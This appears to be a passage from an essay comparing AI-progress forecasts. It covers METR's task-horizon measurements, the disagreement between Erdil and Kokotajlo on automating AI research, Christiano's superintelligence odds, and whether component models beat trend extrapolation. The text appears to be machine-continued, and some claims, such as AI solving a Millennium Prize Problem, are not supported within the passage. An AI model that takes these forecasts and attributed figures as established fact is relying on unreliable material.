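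METR's report was one reason, and AI's progress in mathematics was another. In about two years, models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Patel argues that AI research suits such models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and it can test this directly. Many advances also combine existing ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many researchers had already seen the value of attention.

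Patel also mentions AI companies' use of their own models. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of coding-agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. This is good evidence of adoption but weaker evidence of faster research, because it measures an input to research rather than its output.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the study of image classifiers, expects a longer wait. Erdil told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If the two milestones are close enough to compare, even this more sceptical forecast moved about 15 years earlier in less than two years.

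Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far research labour from AI systems can replace compute and human data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, with a fixed supply of both, improved AI will keep finding better algorithms until it has made many orders of magnitude of progress within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The past record can't settle this because AI companies have never had so much research labour relative to compute. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development.

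Tadepalli accepts that AI research may be accelerating but doubts that automating it would soon lead to expert-level AI in every field, because those fields may need data that AI companies can't easily collect. METR's report has no evidence on whether automating AI research would have that effect. Patel (2026) similarly argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack learning abilities they would need to take over white-collar jobs.

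Some of Erdil's predictions will be easy to check. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in the same year.

### Component models and simpler methods

Component models have probably done better than surveys and crowd forecasts so far. In 2020, Cotra's median was about 2050, while Metaculus users expected AGI around 2070. In 2023, Davidson's model gave about 2040, while the survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for its earlier milestone. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the component models will have been closer both times. But these are only two comparisons, the forecasts used different milestones, and we don't yet know the outcome of either.

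Component models have no clear advantage over extending a trend. From a one-hour horizon in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours by November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 32. METR measured up to 27 hours, though on different tasks, so extending the recent four-month trend came much closer than extending the longer-run seven-month one. Whitfill and colleagues' compute model can't yet be tested against simple extrapolation, because its forecasts differ only once compute growth slows, which they expected around 2028.

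The evidence on intuition is just as limited. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt strongly that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he deferred to the model and chose a later date. Revisions since then have moved back towards his intuition. Earlier in 2025, Lifland's intuition had pointed the other way, and he added more than a year to the forecast of a model that turned out to contain errors.

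A better test is now under way. Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gives a median of February 2027. All these forecasts rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement adds little support for them. But the dates are far enough apart that the actual arrival date could favour one method over another.

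Component models make errors easier to find and correct. When Cotra's date began to look too late, Crox could trace most of the problem to the growth rate of software and recalculate, which nobody can do with a survey median. But there is still no resolved case in which a component model predicted the date of a major capability better than a simple trend did.
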